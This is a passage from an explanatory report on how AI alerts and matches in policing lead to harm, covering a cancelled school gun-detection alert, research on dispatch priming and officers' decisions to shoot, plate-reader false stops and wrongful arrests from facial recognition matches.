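The condition failed partly because the group it called "everyone able to act" kept growing. The cancellation went to the original recipients. Once Smith contacted Douglas, the group also included the precinct, the dispatcher and the officers in the cars, and a notice sent at 7:06 could not have reached people who joined at 7:21. A screenshot makes this worse because it shows the alarming picture but not any later change in the alert's status. The precinct needed a way to check whether the alert was still active, or at least someone who thought to ask.

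The number of recipients also mattered. Suppose staff cancel 4,000 alerts, each of which has also gone to twelve people who took no part in the review. That gives 48,000 chances for someone to miss a cancellation and contact the police. Even if people made this mistake only once in 48,000 times, a very low rate for busy people reading texts on their phones, the district should expect one incident like the one at Kenwood. Sending each alert to three such people instead of twelve would reduce the expected number of incidents to a quarter.

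Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team. Jason Stoddard, who runs school security there, told The Baltimore Banner that "principals are not security experts". His team reviews the picture first and can still send it to a principal to ask who the student is. Stoddard also said the district had never had a false positive, though this probably depends on his definition, because he mentioned contacting parents about toy weapons. Baltimore County's spokesperson pointed out that it has far more students than Charles County, but a larger district will also produce more alerts, and so more chances to miss a cancellation.

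A cancellation may not prevent a police response even if everyone reads it. After the students sued, Omnilert said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", but nothing in the arrangement could ensure this. The district had told administrators that their copies of alerts were for awareness, but left them free to call an officer.

There is a good reason to let people contact the police after a cancellation, because the reviewers could have been wrong. If Allen had been holding a pistol, Smith's call would have been the only step that worked. A ban on such calls would make every mistaken cancellation final. But her call added no new evidence, as far as the public record shows. She was passing on the picture that three people had already rejected. A sensible rule could let anyone report something they have seen for themselves, and require anyone forwarding an alert to give its current status.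 The precinct would then have heard that the safety office had cancelled the alert at 7:06 and that the principal disagreed or had not known about the cancellation.

### Was it a normal accident?

Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, said of the case that when something really bad happens "you have multiple failure points", as reported in The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County schools to retrain staff after AI gun-detection system flub*. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on much the same observation. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some systems will produce serious accidents no matter how careful their operators are.

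Perrow's theory depends on two properties of a system, complex interactions and tight coupling. A system has complex interactions when its parts can affect one another in ways its operators did not plan and cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled when one step follows another so quickly and rigidly that operators have no room to stop, improvise or make substitutions. In a system with both properties, small failures combine in ways nobody anticipated and spread before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow called the result a normal accident because it follows from how the system is built.

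Kenwood does not fit well with a theory of tightly coupled systems, which move too fast to stop. People had seventeen spare minutes and several easy ways to check, including phoning any of the three reviewers. Coupling became tight only at 7:21, when officers set off for a reported weapon and were two minutes from arriving. The theory cannot explain why nobody used the eleven quiet minutes before that to check.

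Whether the incident was complex in Perrow's sense is harder to judge. Probably nobody anticipated that a zoomed-in picture would distract a principal from a text message. But it was foreseeable that one of fifteen people would miss a cancellation and call the police, and Charles County's arrangement already guarded against that. Perrow had a separate category for accidents in which parts fail in a sequence that designers could have anticipated, and Kenwood belongs there. This conclusion is more hopeful than his main theory, because such accidents can be prevented.

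Perrow warned that extra safeguards add new connections to a system, and that these can cause accidents of their own. That warning does apply here. The district copied principals in on alerts to make schools safer, and the cancelled alert reached the police through one of those copies.

Perrow's critics Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied flight operations on American aircraft carriers in the 1980s and found that crews did dangerous, fast-moving work with surprisingly few accidents. The crews trained constantly, and even the most junior sailor on deck could halt a landing. In Baltimore County, by contrast, any of the fifteen recipients could set a police response in motion, but only a few safety staff could cancel an alert, and even they could not call back officers they did not know were coming.

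### What the recommendations would have stopped

The inspector general's first recommendation was that the district's safety office review how many people receive alerts. If principals had received alerts only after safety staff validated them, Smith would have had no picture to forward, and the incident would have ended at 7:06. This change would have worked whether she missed the cancellation or ignored it. Removing only a few police recipients would not have changed the outcome, because Smith would still have received the picture.

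Moving staff from text messages to the Omnilert app, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, addresses the missed cancellation. If the app shows the cancellation next to the picture, it would probably have stopped someone who saw the picture but missed a separate text. It would not have stopped a principal who knew about the cancellation and went ahead anyway, and people can still take screenshots of the app.

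The inspector general also called for training twice a year for senior school staff and county police. The district had told investigators that administrators received training in person before the system went live, but it could produce no attendance logs, and the inspector general found only a few meetings and no individual instruction. UA.News states that Smith had no Omnilert training at all. She told investigators that she had tried to contact safety staff, but the published accounts do not establish whether this was before or after she contacted Douglas. If it was after, training might have taught her to ring the safety office first. If it was before, she already knew whom to ask, and the failure was that nobody answered. The district says it retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025.

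The police half of that training could matter more. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's warning that the district loses control over alert notifications once law enforcement is involved. So after 7:17, only a check by the police could have stopped the response. None of the reported recommendations expressly requires such a check. The students' request to the court comes closer, since UA.News reports that they want procedures that prevent police from responding to cancelled alerts. Four minutes passed between Smith's message to Douglas and the dispatch of the cars, enough time for Douglas or the precinct to call the safety office and ask whether the alert had been cancelled.

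## What a warning of a weapon does to officers' decisions

The principal at Kenwood may have told the school's police officer that the object "might not" be a weapon, but patrol cars responded to a report of a person with a weapon. Uncertainty is also lost in emergency control rooms that don't use AI, and researchers have studied how this happens and how it affects the officers who arrive. They call the effect of advance information on officers' decisions dispatch priming.

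### How doubt drops out of a message

On 16 July 2009 a woman in Cambridge, Massachusetts, called 911 about two men who had pushed their way into a house. One was Henry Louis Gates Jr., a Harvard professor whose own front door had jammed. Gillooly (2020), a sociologist and former 911 call-taker, went through the recordings line by line in *How 911 callers and call-takers impact police encounters with the public*.

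The caller said she didn't know what was happening. She mentioned two suitcases and twice suggested the men might live there. The call-taker asked whether they might have been breaking in, and she said she had no idea. He asked whether they had kicked the door in, and she said they had pushed it. He then asked which apartment they "broke into". The dispatcher sent officers to a "possible" break-in in progress, adding that two suspects had barged into the home and had suitcases. Sergeant James Crowley drove the wrong way down a one-way street to get there and arrested Gates after a heated argument.

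After all this, the message still included the word "possible" but not the caller's reasons for doubt. She had mentioned the suitcases as a sign that the men lived there, but by the time Crowley heard about them, they sounded like part of a burglary.

Gillooly blames the procedure as much as the call-taker. Call-takers have to pick an incident type from a fixed list, and each type has a priority that affects how many cars go and how fast they drive. The list included "breaking and entering" and some milder types, but it had no type for a caller who doubted that there was a crime. Radio messages also have to be short. Call-takers may face discipline for underestimating a danger, but they usually hear nothing more if they overestimate it.

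In the opinion piece *The first lesson of fielding 911 calls* (Los Angeles Times; Suffolk University, 2022), a 911 call-taker admits to having been an "alarmist" herself. She had learned that it was better to send a high-priority response first and scale it down later. Patrol cars can turn round, but it is harder to change what an officer already expects to find. Asking the caller another question can be enough to prevent this. When she reported a suspicious man, a veteran dispatcher asked whether the caller might know him.

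A control room can remove the uncertainty from a gun alert in the same way if it enters a reviewer's "possible gun" as "person with a weapon" because that is the nearest incident type on its list. The officers then hear a stronger claim than the software's output could support, even though nobody has lied.

### Does the rating change what officers see?

Officers tend to find more danger at calls that a control room has rated as dangerous, but this is weak evidence that the rating itself affects them, since many of those calls really are dangerous. In *Lights and Sirens*, Gillooly (2022) studied 20,764 calls about mental health crises and public assaults at a control room in southeast Michigan. Each call went to whichever call-taker was free, so the assignment was nearly random. Some call-takers rated the same kinds of call as high priority much more often than others did, which allowed her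 to estimate how much the rating itself affected the officers.

A high priority rating from the control room made officers about 42 percentage points more likely to rate the call as high priority once they were at the scene. The effect was strongest for mental health crises, which are often more open to interpretation than fights.

The study measures a code that officers entered, and some of them may have left the call-taker's code in place. The code also does not directly measure force. Council on Criminal Justice (2024), in a summary of the study, suggests that fewer inflated ratings could reduce the use of force, but says that researchers have yet to test this.

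### Taylor's experiment

Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, tested this, though in a simulator. His 306 volunteers were serving officers from 18 agencies in two states. According to Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*, most were male patrol officers, with an average of 11 years on the job.

Each officer stood alone with a laser pistol in front of a blank screen and heard the same call about a possible trespass in progress. A man the caller did not recognise was walking around a house and peering in at the windows. About a third of the officers heard nothing more. The rest heard one of two updates, chosen at random, either that the man appeared to be holding a gun or that he appeared to be talking on a mobile phone.

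The screen then showed a man who fitted the description, facing the officer with his hands in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds he whipped out his right hand and pointed something at the officer. For about half the officers it was a phone, held as if to film them, and for the others it was a handgun.

| Update before arrival | Shot the man when he drew a phone | Shot the man when he drew a gun |
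|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 100% |
| "Appears to be holding a gun" | 62% | 100% |
| "Appears to be talking on a cell phone" | 6% | 100% |

Because Taylor assigned the radio updates at random, they very likely caused the differences in the middle column. The false mention of a gun more than doubled the rate of mistaken shootings, while the true mention of a phone cut it by nearly four-fifths. This suggests that a control room could prevent some shootings by passing on innocent details as faithfully as alarming ones.

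The officers did not notice that the dispatch information had influenced them. Taylor told the newspaper Inlander, in *Study: Cops with erroneous dispatch information more likely to shoot in error*, that they usually explained their decision by the movement of the hand coming out of the pocket, and that none mentioned the dispatch information. He attributes the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to overlook the rest. An officer who is asked in an inquiry why they fired may therefore answer honestly and still leave out part of the cause.

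The exact percentages are uncertain. If Taylor divided the officers evenly, each figure in the middle column comes from about 50 people. The true rates could then easily be anywhere from about 50% to 75% where the study found 62%, and from about 16% to 40% where it found 28%. Even so, the 34-point gap is too large to put down to chance.

The experiment used a single, difficult scene. Few people thrust a phone at a police officer as though aiming a pistol, and an officer facing a screen cannot step behind a car or talk to the man first. The 62% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many officers would shoot someone holding a phone on a real call. The volunteers may also have expected to shoot somebody because they had just picked up a training pistol, which might explain why 28% fired after hearing only about a trespasser.

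### Which part of the decision changes

A warning of a weapon could make an officer more ready to shoot before seeing anyone, or it could change how the officer interprets what the person does. Training and procedure would have to address these two effects differently. *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, 2018) tries to separate them with the drift diffusion model, which psychologists use to study quick choices between two options.

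In the model, a person collects noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, "shoot" at the top or "don't shoot" at the bottom. The starting point is higher if they lean towards shooting before they see anything. The drift rate is the average speed and direction in which the evidence then moves. A clear view of a gun moves the evidence up quickly, and a clear view of a phone moves it down. The distance between the boundaries is how much evidence the person needs to decide, so a cautious person sets them far apart and takes longer.

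In their last study, 100 officers looked at photographs of men holding either a handgun or something harmless, such as a wallet. They had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Half of the officers, chosen at random, first saw a short written description for two seconds. On half of their trials, it said the man was armed. The researchers told these officers that this information was generally but not always correct, and it was right 75% of the time.

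These officers shot unarmed men in 21.7% of trials after a false warning, compared with 13.3% when the message did not mention a weapon. True warnings cut the share of armed men they failed to shoot from 25.0% to 14.5%.

The warning worked mainly through the drift rate. When it was false, evidence that the man was unarmed built up more slowly, as if the officers were asking "is that a gun?" instead of "what is that?" The starting point, however, moved slightly towards not shooting. Johnson and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and they suspect that people who knew the warnings could be wrong overcorrected. They compared the boundaries (how much evidence a person needs before deciding) only between officers and students, and found the officers more cautious. Their results therefore do not show whether a warning makes an officer demand less evidence.

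A small calculation shows how these changes combine. Let a be the distance between the boundaries, z the height of the starting point above "don't shoot", and v the speed at which the evidence drifts down when the man is unarmed. With the noise fixed at one unit, the chance that it carries the evidence up to "shoot" anyway is

P = (e^(2vz) − 1) / (e^(2va) − 1)

In the table, the changes caused by the warning are about the size that the researchers estimated, and the other values are invented.

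| Situation | a | z | v | Chance of shooting an unarmed man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 12% |
| False warning, slower drift only | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 23% |
| False warning, slower drift and lower starting point | 1 | 0.43 | 1.2 | 18% |
| The same, with the boundaries 50% further apart | 1.5 | 0.645 | 1.2 | 10% |

The lower starting point offsets less than half of the harm caused by the warning. Several participants said they had tried to ignore the warnings. That effort may have made them less inclined to shoot at the start without stopping the warning from influencing how they saw the object. Telling officers to keep an open mind is therefore unlikely to be enough.

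Moving the boundaries apart has a larger effect, but the decision then takes about twice as long. An officer standing in the open a few metres from the person may not have that time, while one behind a car at the far end of a car park probably does. Taylor's own experiment led him to the same lesson, and in the University of Colorado Denver's *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020) he recommends tactics that give officers more time.

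Pressing a button in response to a photograph is very different from police work. IAED Journal's *Use of force decision making processes* objects that a still picture shows no threatening behaviour, and that officers do not typically shoot people simply for having a gun. The objection is sound, although the organisation behind the journal promotes its own script for handling police calls. The experiment tests how well people recognise an object under pressure, which is only one part of a decision to shoot. Taylor's video included a threatening movement, and the warning had a larger effect there.

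### From a caller to a camera

All of these studies concern human dispatch or, in the case of Johnson and colleagues, a written message standing in for it. None tested an alert from an AI system. But an officer who hears "man with a gun" over the radio may not know whether the report came from a neighbour or a camera, so the words should have much the same effect either way. This is less certain when officers know that software raised the alarm. They might trust it more than a caller because it seems objective, or less because they have responded to many false alerts.

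A caller can answer questions, and the one in Cambridge tried to explain why the men might live there. A camera can't, but it supplies a picture that officers could look at before they get out of the car. Taylor's results suggest that an accurate description of a harmless object protects people, so a clear image of a bag of crisps might do the same. An unclear image could increase the danger, because officers would see it after somebody had told them it showed a gun.

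How often the warnings are true also matters. In the photograph task, a warning cut officers' errors with armed men by 10.5 percentage points and raised their errors with unarmed men by 8.4. If p is the share of warnings that are true, warnings reduce the total number of errors only when

10.5p > 8.4(1 − p)

or when p is above about 44%. The warnings in the experiment cleared that easily at 75%, but a gun detector in a school, where real guns are very rare, would probably fall far short. Someone who considers it five times worse to miss an armed man than to shoot an unarmed one would accept warnings that were true only 14% of the time. These are rough figures. Officers would probably react less to warnings they knew were usually wrong, and even the messages that did not mention a weapon carried a hint, because only a quarter of the men who followed them were armed.

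Repeating Taylor's experiment with AI alerts would be fairly easy. Some officers would hear that a caller had seen a gun and others that a camera had detected one, with or without the picture. Police forces that buy gun detectors have good reason to want the results before their officers respond to real alerts.

### Stopped for another car's plate

The nearest thing to field evidence comes from plate readers, which can send alerts straight to patrol officers. An alert that a car is stolen works much like a warning of a gun, because many American police forces train officers to treat a stolen car as a high-risk stop. In such a stop, officers stay behind their own cars with guns drawn and order everyone out.

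In San Francisco in 2009, a number plate reader on a police car misread one digit of Denise Green's plate and matched her Lexus to a stolen plate from a grey truck. It was dark, and the officers in that car could not see the plate clearly, so they radioed the alert to others. The sergeant who stopped her assumed they had checked the plate and did not read it himself, although he had been directly behind her car. Several officers pointed guns at Green, who was 47, and made her kneel in handcuffs.

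In Aurora, Colorado, in August 2020, the plate reader seems to have read the characters correctly. The plate number on Brittney Gilliam's car matched that of a stolen motorcycle from Montana. Officers drew their guns and made Gilliam and four girls, the youngest aged six, lie face down in a car park. They handcuffed some of the children. The officers had not checked the state or the type of vehicle, though one look at the car would have shown that neither matched. The city later paid $1.9 million to settle the family's lawsuit.

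In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, stopped Joel Feder, a motoring journalist, because of an incorrect record in the national crime database. He was driving a Range Rover on loan from the manufacturer, with the plate 34 10 DTM. CBS News' *Flock cameras wrongly flag plates as stolen, lead to police stop* (2026) explains that someone reporting a similar plate in California had entered it in the database as "34 DTM", without the two small digits in the middle. Cameras made by Flock, which supplies plate readers to more than 5,000 American police agencies, then flagged Feder's car twice. Four police cars surrounded him. He got out with his hands up, and an officer patted him down.

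According to the police report, published by The Drive (2026), an officer ran 34DTM through the national database and found a matching entry. But the alert came from that entry, so the search could only confirm that the entry existed. It would have been more useful to compare the entry with the car's plate, which had two more digits.

The correction then spread more slowly than the error had. *How Flock cameras wrongly tracked me for days over stolen plates*, in The Drive, reports that an officer told Feder the cameras were tracking four other cars with similar plates around Minnesota that week. The officer also advised him to drive straight home and leave the car there, because police in the next town might stop him again. *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026), in Pickup Truck Talk, describes a stop of another Range Rover because of the same record. By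 then police already knew the entry was wrong and it was still producing alerts, so reading the plate was no longer the only step skipped.

*Flock Cameras Are Going To Get Drivers Killed* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Colorado driver whom police stopped repeatedly because of a mix-up between a zero and a letter O. After the first stop, nobody seems to have prevented the same alert from going out again.

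In both the Plymouth and Colorado stops, the plate reader matched a car to a flawed record rather than creating false information itself. It checked every passing car, all day, in places where no officer would have been looking for a match.

### "Officers must act on what they are told"

Police usually reply that officers cannot investigate a warning before responding to it. If a dispatcher reports that a man has a gun, an officer who waits for proof may die or let someone else die. Taylor largely accepts this. In a passage that Police1 quotes, he writes that it may be "unreasonable to assume officers won't use the information dispatch provides them".

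Taylor's results give the reply some support. Every officer who faced the gun fired, including those who had heard that the man was on his phone, but Taylor had the impression that this group fired much later. He did not present that impression as a measured result. If he is right, an officer wrongly reassured by the control room could be shot during the delay. Control rooms therefore should not withhold reports of possible weapons, and an unconfirmed gun alert can justify sending someone to look.

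The reply does not show that officers must arrive in a particular way. They can act on a warning by stopping farther away, taking cover and calling out to the person, which also gives them more time to see what is in the person's hand. That delay may lead to deaths if someone is already shooting, but it is much less dangerous when a camera has flagged an object and nobody has heard a shot or called 911.

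Under American law, too, an instruction alone does not make a stop lawful. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court let officers rely on another force's bulletin to stop a suspect if the issuing force had good grounds for suspicion. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), it held that an anonymous tip about a young man with a gun did not by itself justify stopping and searching him, and it declined to make an exception for guns. Unlike an anonymous tip, an AI alert comes with a picture, which officers have reason to inspect before they act on the alert. When Denise Green sued, a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that a jury should decide whether the stop was lawful, noting that San Francisco trained its officers to verify an alert before stopping anyone.

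The reply is weak for plate readers, even if its premise is accepted. The record in Plymouth was for plate 34DTM, which was not the plate on Feder's car, so acting on that information would have meant leaving him alone. Reading a plate takes seconds, and officers can usually do it from behind the car before anyone is in danger. Flock similarly told CBS News that police should not stop a car based on an alert alone.

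The alert also did not determine how much force the police used. *A Flock Camera Error Ended With An Auto Journalist Detained By Police* (Kalmowitz, 2026) reports that Plymouth officers told Feder and his wife that police in nearby Minneapolis would "definitely" have approached them with guns drawn. If so, the same faulty record would have led to a pat-down in Plymouth and an armed stop in Minneapolis, depending on how each force had trained its officers to respond.

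## How an AI error passes human review

More people usually review a facial recognition match than a license plate alert. An analyst, a detective, a witness and a judge may all consider the match before anyone makes an arrest, yet American police have repeatedly arrested innocent people after a false match. The extra reviews helped little because most of the reviewers relied on the same resemblance that had caused the software's error.

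### From a blurry still to an arrest

In October 2018, a camera recorded a man stealing watches from a shop in Detroit. The police later arrested Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan et al., 2025) uses documents from his lawsuit to describe, step by step, the search that led to his arrest.

Investigators took three stills from the video, and the police rated their quality as poor. An image analyst with the Michigan State Police nevertheless used software to compare them with a gallery of about 49 million pictures, mostly driving licence and arrest photographs. The software scores each picture by how closely it resembles the unknown face and lists the highest-scoring pictures as candidates. The analyst used two such programs, and each returned 243 candidates.

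An expired licence photograph of Williams came ninth on one program's list, and the second program did not list him. His current licence photograph was also in the gallery but appeared on neither list. The analyst compared the pictures by eye, noted several matching features and chose Williams as the investigative lead. A detective who received only that lead would not know that eight pictures had scored higher or that the second program had not listed him.

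The detective put the old licence photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who worked for the shop. She had seen the thief only on the video. She picked Williams, and the detective used her choice to get a warrant. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his house in front of his wife and daughters.

A wrong candidate can look convincing because the gallery is so large. Suppose the software gives a high score to one innocent face in a million. A gallery of 49 million pictures would then produce about 49 high scores for innocent people. If the thief's picture is not in the gallery, every candidate is innocent, but the list looks much the same. A larger gallery is more likely to include the thief, but it also contains closer lookalikes.

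### Why the line-up is not a second opinion

A line-up tests a witness's memory by placing the suspect among "fillers", people whom the police know to be innocent. The test works only if an innocent suspect is no more likely to be picked than a filler. Facial recognition breaks that condition because it selects the suspect for looking like the culprit. According to a legal complaint by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), quoted in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026), the fillers add to the problem because police choose them to resemble the suspect, not the culprit. The fillers are therefore likely to look less like the culprit than the suspect does.

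Bayes' rule shows how much evidence this destroys. A witness's choice multiplies the odds that the suspect is guilty by

P(witness picks the suspect, if guilty) / P(witness picks the suspect, if innocent)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. When the suspect is innocent, the witness still picks someone half the time. In a fair line-up of six, the suspect gets one-sixth of those picks, so the witness picks him about 8% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by about seven. If the software finds suspects who look so much like the culprit that witnesses pick an innocent one 40% of the time, being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The detective sees a witness pick the suspect in either case.

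Police had this problem before facial recognition, for instance when someone phoned to say that a neighbour looked like the man on the news. But a caller knows relatively few people, while software can search tens of millions of strangers for the closest resemblance. Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, count at least seven wrongful arrests in which a line-up built on a software match misled the witness. Detroit has since stopped its officers from seeking a warrant based only on a software match and a line-up identification.

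The Eurasia Review opinion piece *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* proposes setting aside the software's match and asking what reliable, independent evidence still connects the person to the crime. This is a good test if "independent" means evidence that is unlikely to point to an innocent lookalike. Matching fingerprints from the scene pass the test, even if the police compared them only because of the face match. A line-up identification fails it, as does a detective's own comparison of the two photographs.

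Jalil Richardson's case in Florida shows how a line-up can fail to catch a facial recognition error. In April 2025 someone sold a stolen car in Jacksonville, and software flagged Richardson as an "85 percent match". He lived 400 miles away in North Carolina, and his time cards showed he was at work at the time of the sale. Investigators showed a line-up to the buyer and the buyer's brother. Even if both men picked Richardson, the second choice would add little, since anyone who had seen the culprit might pick the same lookalike. Richardson spent 86 days in custody. The sheriff's office said it was wrong to assume that facial recognition had decided the matter, but Reason found no record of any other investigative step besides the line-up.

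### Angela Lipps and the face on the card

In April and May 2025 a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks in Fargo, North Dakota, and neighbouring West Fargo. A West Fargo investigator ran the face on one of the cards through Clearview AI, a program that compares faces with pictures collected from the internet. The program returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. West Fargo police passed the lead to Fargo police, where a detective, Lucas Heck, obtained a warrant for her arrest.

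On 14 July 2025, US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting, about 1,200 miles from Fargo. She spent 163 days in custody, first in Tennessee and then in North Dakota, until prosecutors dropped the charges and she was released on 24 December. Her lawyer had produced bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* notes that part of her detention in Tennessee also involved unrelated probation violations, so the false match may not account for all of it.

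FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* quotes Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, as saying that his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had searched the bank's surveillance pictures as well as the photograph on the card. The face on a fake card need not belong to the person carrying it. Even if the software was right that the photograph looked like Lipps, the detective would have had no evidence that she had been in the bank, and a more accurate program would not have changed that.

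The simplest check was to compare Lipps with the surveillance footage before asking for a warrant. According to her lawsuit, she has a neck tattoo and the woman in the footage did not. If so, the comparison could have ended the case in minutes. Police could also have checked the bank records that led to her release in December, which already existed in July. Lipps told supporters that nobody interviewed her during 108 days in the Tennessee jail, and she says, according to A&E Crime + Investigation, that a five-minute conversation with a detective finally secured her release.

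A detective might reasonably avoid phoning a fraud suspect, who could then disappear, but that does not explain a failure to compare pictures the police already had. West Fargo's police also had the match, and Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports the lawsuit's claim that they declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match. If that is true, two neighbouring forces drew opposite conclusions from the same software output.

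Fargo's police first insisted that they had used the right safeguards. A week later, in March 2026, the chief apologised (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). The city still denies breaking the law. In its response to the lawsuit, the city says that investigators used other methods alongside the match, but admits that the force had no written policy on facial recognition and gave no training in its use (Biometric Update, *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

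### At least sixteen arrests

Warren and colleagues used a count of seven confirmed misidentifications, which is now out of date. By April 2026 Yu and Wessler could name 14 people whom American police had wrongly arrested after a false match, and by June the ACLU counted 15. In September Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, put the number at 16 or more, according to Attack of the Fanboy. This is the highest count by a specialist, but it comes from a brief second-hand report.

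The count of 16 may already be too low. Police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio over a bad cheque in 2024, but he is not on the ACLU's April list, and it is unclear whether Garvie included him. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge allowed his lawsuit to go ahead in November 2026.

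Cases can also take years to surface. Military police in Oklahoma detained Kimberlee Williams in June 2021 on warrants from Maryland, a state she had never visited, but the ACLU did not add her to its list until 2026. A bank investigator had sent a picture of a fraud suspect to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators, and a recipient ran a search and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator told one county's police that facial recognition had identified her, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case.

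So one search by an unnamed person became the basis for warrants in three counties. Two University of Virginia researchers argue in Salon that AI systems produce probabilities and people treat them as certainties. The problem was worse in the second and third counties, where police had no probability to consider and may not have known that software was involved. According to Yu and Wessler, police also concealed their reliance on facial recognition from the court that issued the warrant. When a warrant application leaves out the search, the judge can't question it. If the defendant never learns about it either, they can't report it to anyone tracking such cases.

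Nobody can work out an error rate from the 16 known mistaken arrests in America since 2019. They are mostly cases that ended in a lawsuit or a news story, and there is no full count of American searches. British forces make more than 25,000 searches a month on their national database. If American forces run anything like as many, police could fairly argue that 16 mistakes is a small number.

In Britain, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom it had wrongly arrested and held for 13 hours after a facial recognition match. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes another case, in which police arrested Alvi Choudhury over a burglary 100 miles away. He said the officers who came to interview him told him they knew he was not the suspect once they had looked at the footage and his picture. They apparently compared the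 images at the interview, but someone should have done so before the arrest.

### How well people check a face

Guidance from the Major Cities Chiefs Association, which represents American police chiefs, describes the analyst's review of the candidate matches as "arguably the most important" step in a facial recognition search. Yet people are bad at matching unfamiliar faces, even with good photographs.

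In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues tested how well people review the matches suggested by a system that officials use to screen passport applications for fraud. Participants saw a photograph and a list of candidates that the software had picked from a large passport database, and had to decide which candidate, if any, was the same person. Students made mistakes on more than half of the lists for adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better, so practice alone had apparently taught them little. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, scored about 20 percentage points higher.

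Judging whether two faces match is even harder when the reviewer has already seen the computer's answer. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), John Howard and colleagues asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely it was that two pictures showed the same person. Some first saw a label saying that a computer or another person had judged the faces to be the same or different. The labels shifted their ratings by a full step on the scale.

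Howard and colleagues analysed the ratings with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they require. Suppose each pair of faces gives the viewer an impression of similarity that varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of one. It averages 0 for different people and d for the same person. The viewer says "same" when the impression is stronger than a criterion, c. The chance of wrongly calling two different people the same is then

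P(false match) = 1 − Φ(c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The labels left d roughly unchanged, which means that the volunteers were still examining the faces just as well. What moved was c. In an invented example with d = 1.5 and c = 0.75, a viewer wrongly matches 23% of different-person pairs. If a "same" label lowers c to 0.25, the rate rises to 40%. The viewer also recognises more of the true matches, 89% instead of 77%. But every face on a police candidate list arrives with an implied "same", so in that setting the pressure is always towards a match.

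The volunteers trusted computers more than people to identify faces, but a label from a person influenced them as much as one from a computer. The influence may therefore come from hearing any verdict first, in which case a warning that computers make mistakes would do little to reduce it.

A shop camera's picture can contain so little detail that even careful review is close to guesswork. Merino and colleagues showed 320 pairs of faces to 100 untrained people, mostly students, and gave them 15 seconds for each pair. One picture in each pair was sharp. The researchers had reduced the resolution of the other so that only 5 to 30 pixels separated the centres of the eyes. They also ran a recognition program on the same pairs. The certainty score below counts a definite answer as 100%, "probably" as 50% and "unsure" as zero.

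| Pixels between the eyes | People correct | People's certainty | Software correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

At ten pixels, people were right about half the time and almost as sure of themselves as at thirty. The score for five pixels is below 50% partly because "unsure" could not count as correct. The software did far better until the picture had almost no detail left. That doesn't show that police could do without a human check, because the program compared one pair at a time and could reject a pair, while a search of 49 million pictures brings up the closest strangers in a whole state. The lookalikes in this experiment came from fewer than 18,000 men, so real candidates could be even harder for people to reject.

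Forensic experts do better than amateurs with good images, but not with bad ones. In an earlier study that Merino and colleagues describe, 17 trained examiners were right 94–99% of the time with the best images and 45–54% of the time with the worst. But they were also less certain when the images were worse. An expert who writes "cannot tell" can stop a false match that a confident amateur would pass on.

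### When people do not follow the machine

Many experiments on AI advice have detected automation bias, but others have found little or none, according to a review by Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*. Results were also mixed among studies of professionals working in their own field. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute much of the conflict to researchers testing different tasks on different kinds of people and describing both poorly.

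The best military evidence is fairly encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Each gave an answer, received advice from an "AI" or a "human analyst", and could then change the answer. On the easier rounds, where participants could verify the aircraft's features, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, against 9.0% for the public. In the trials where that advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

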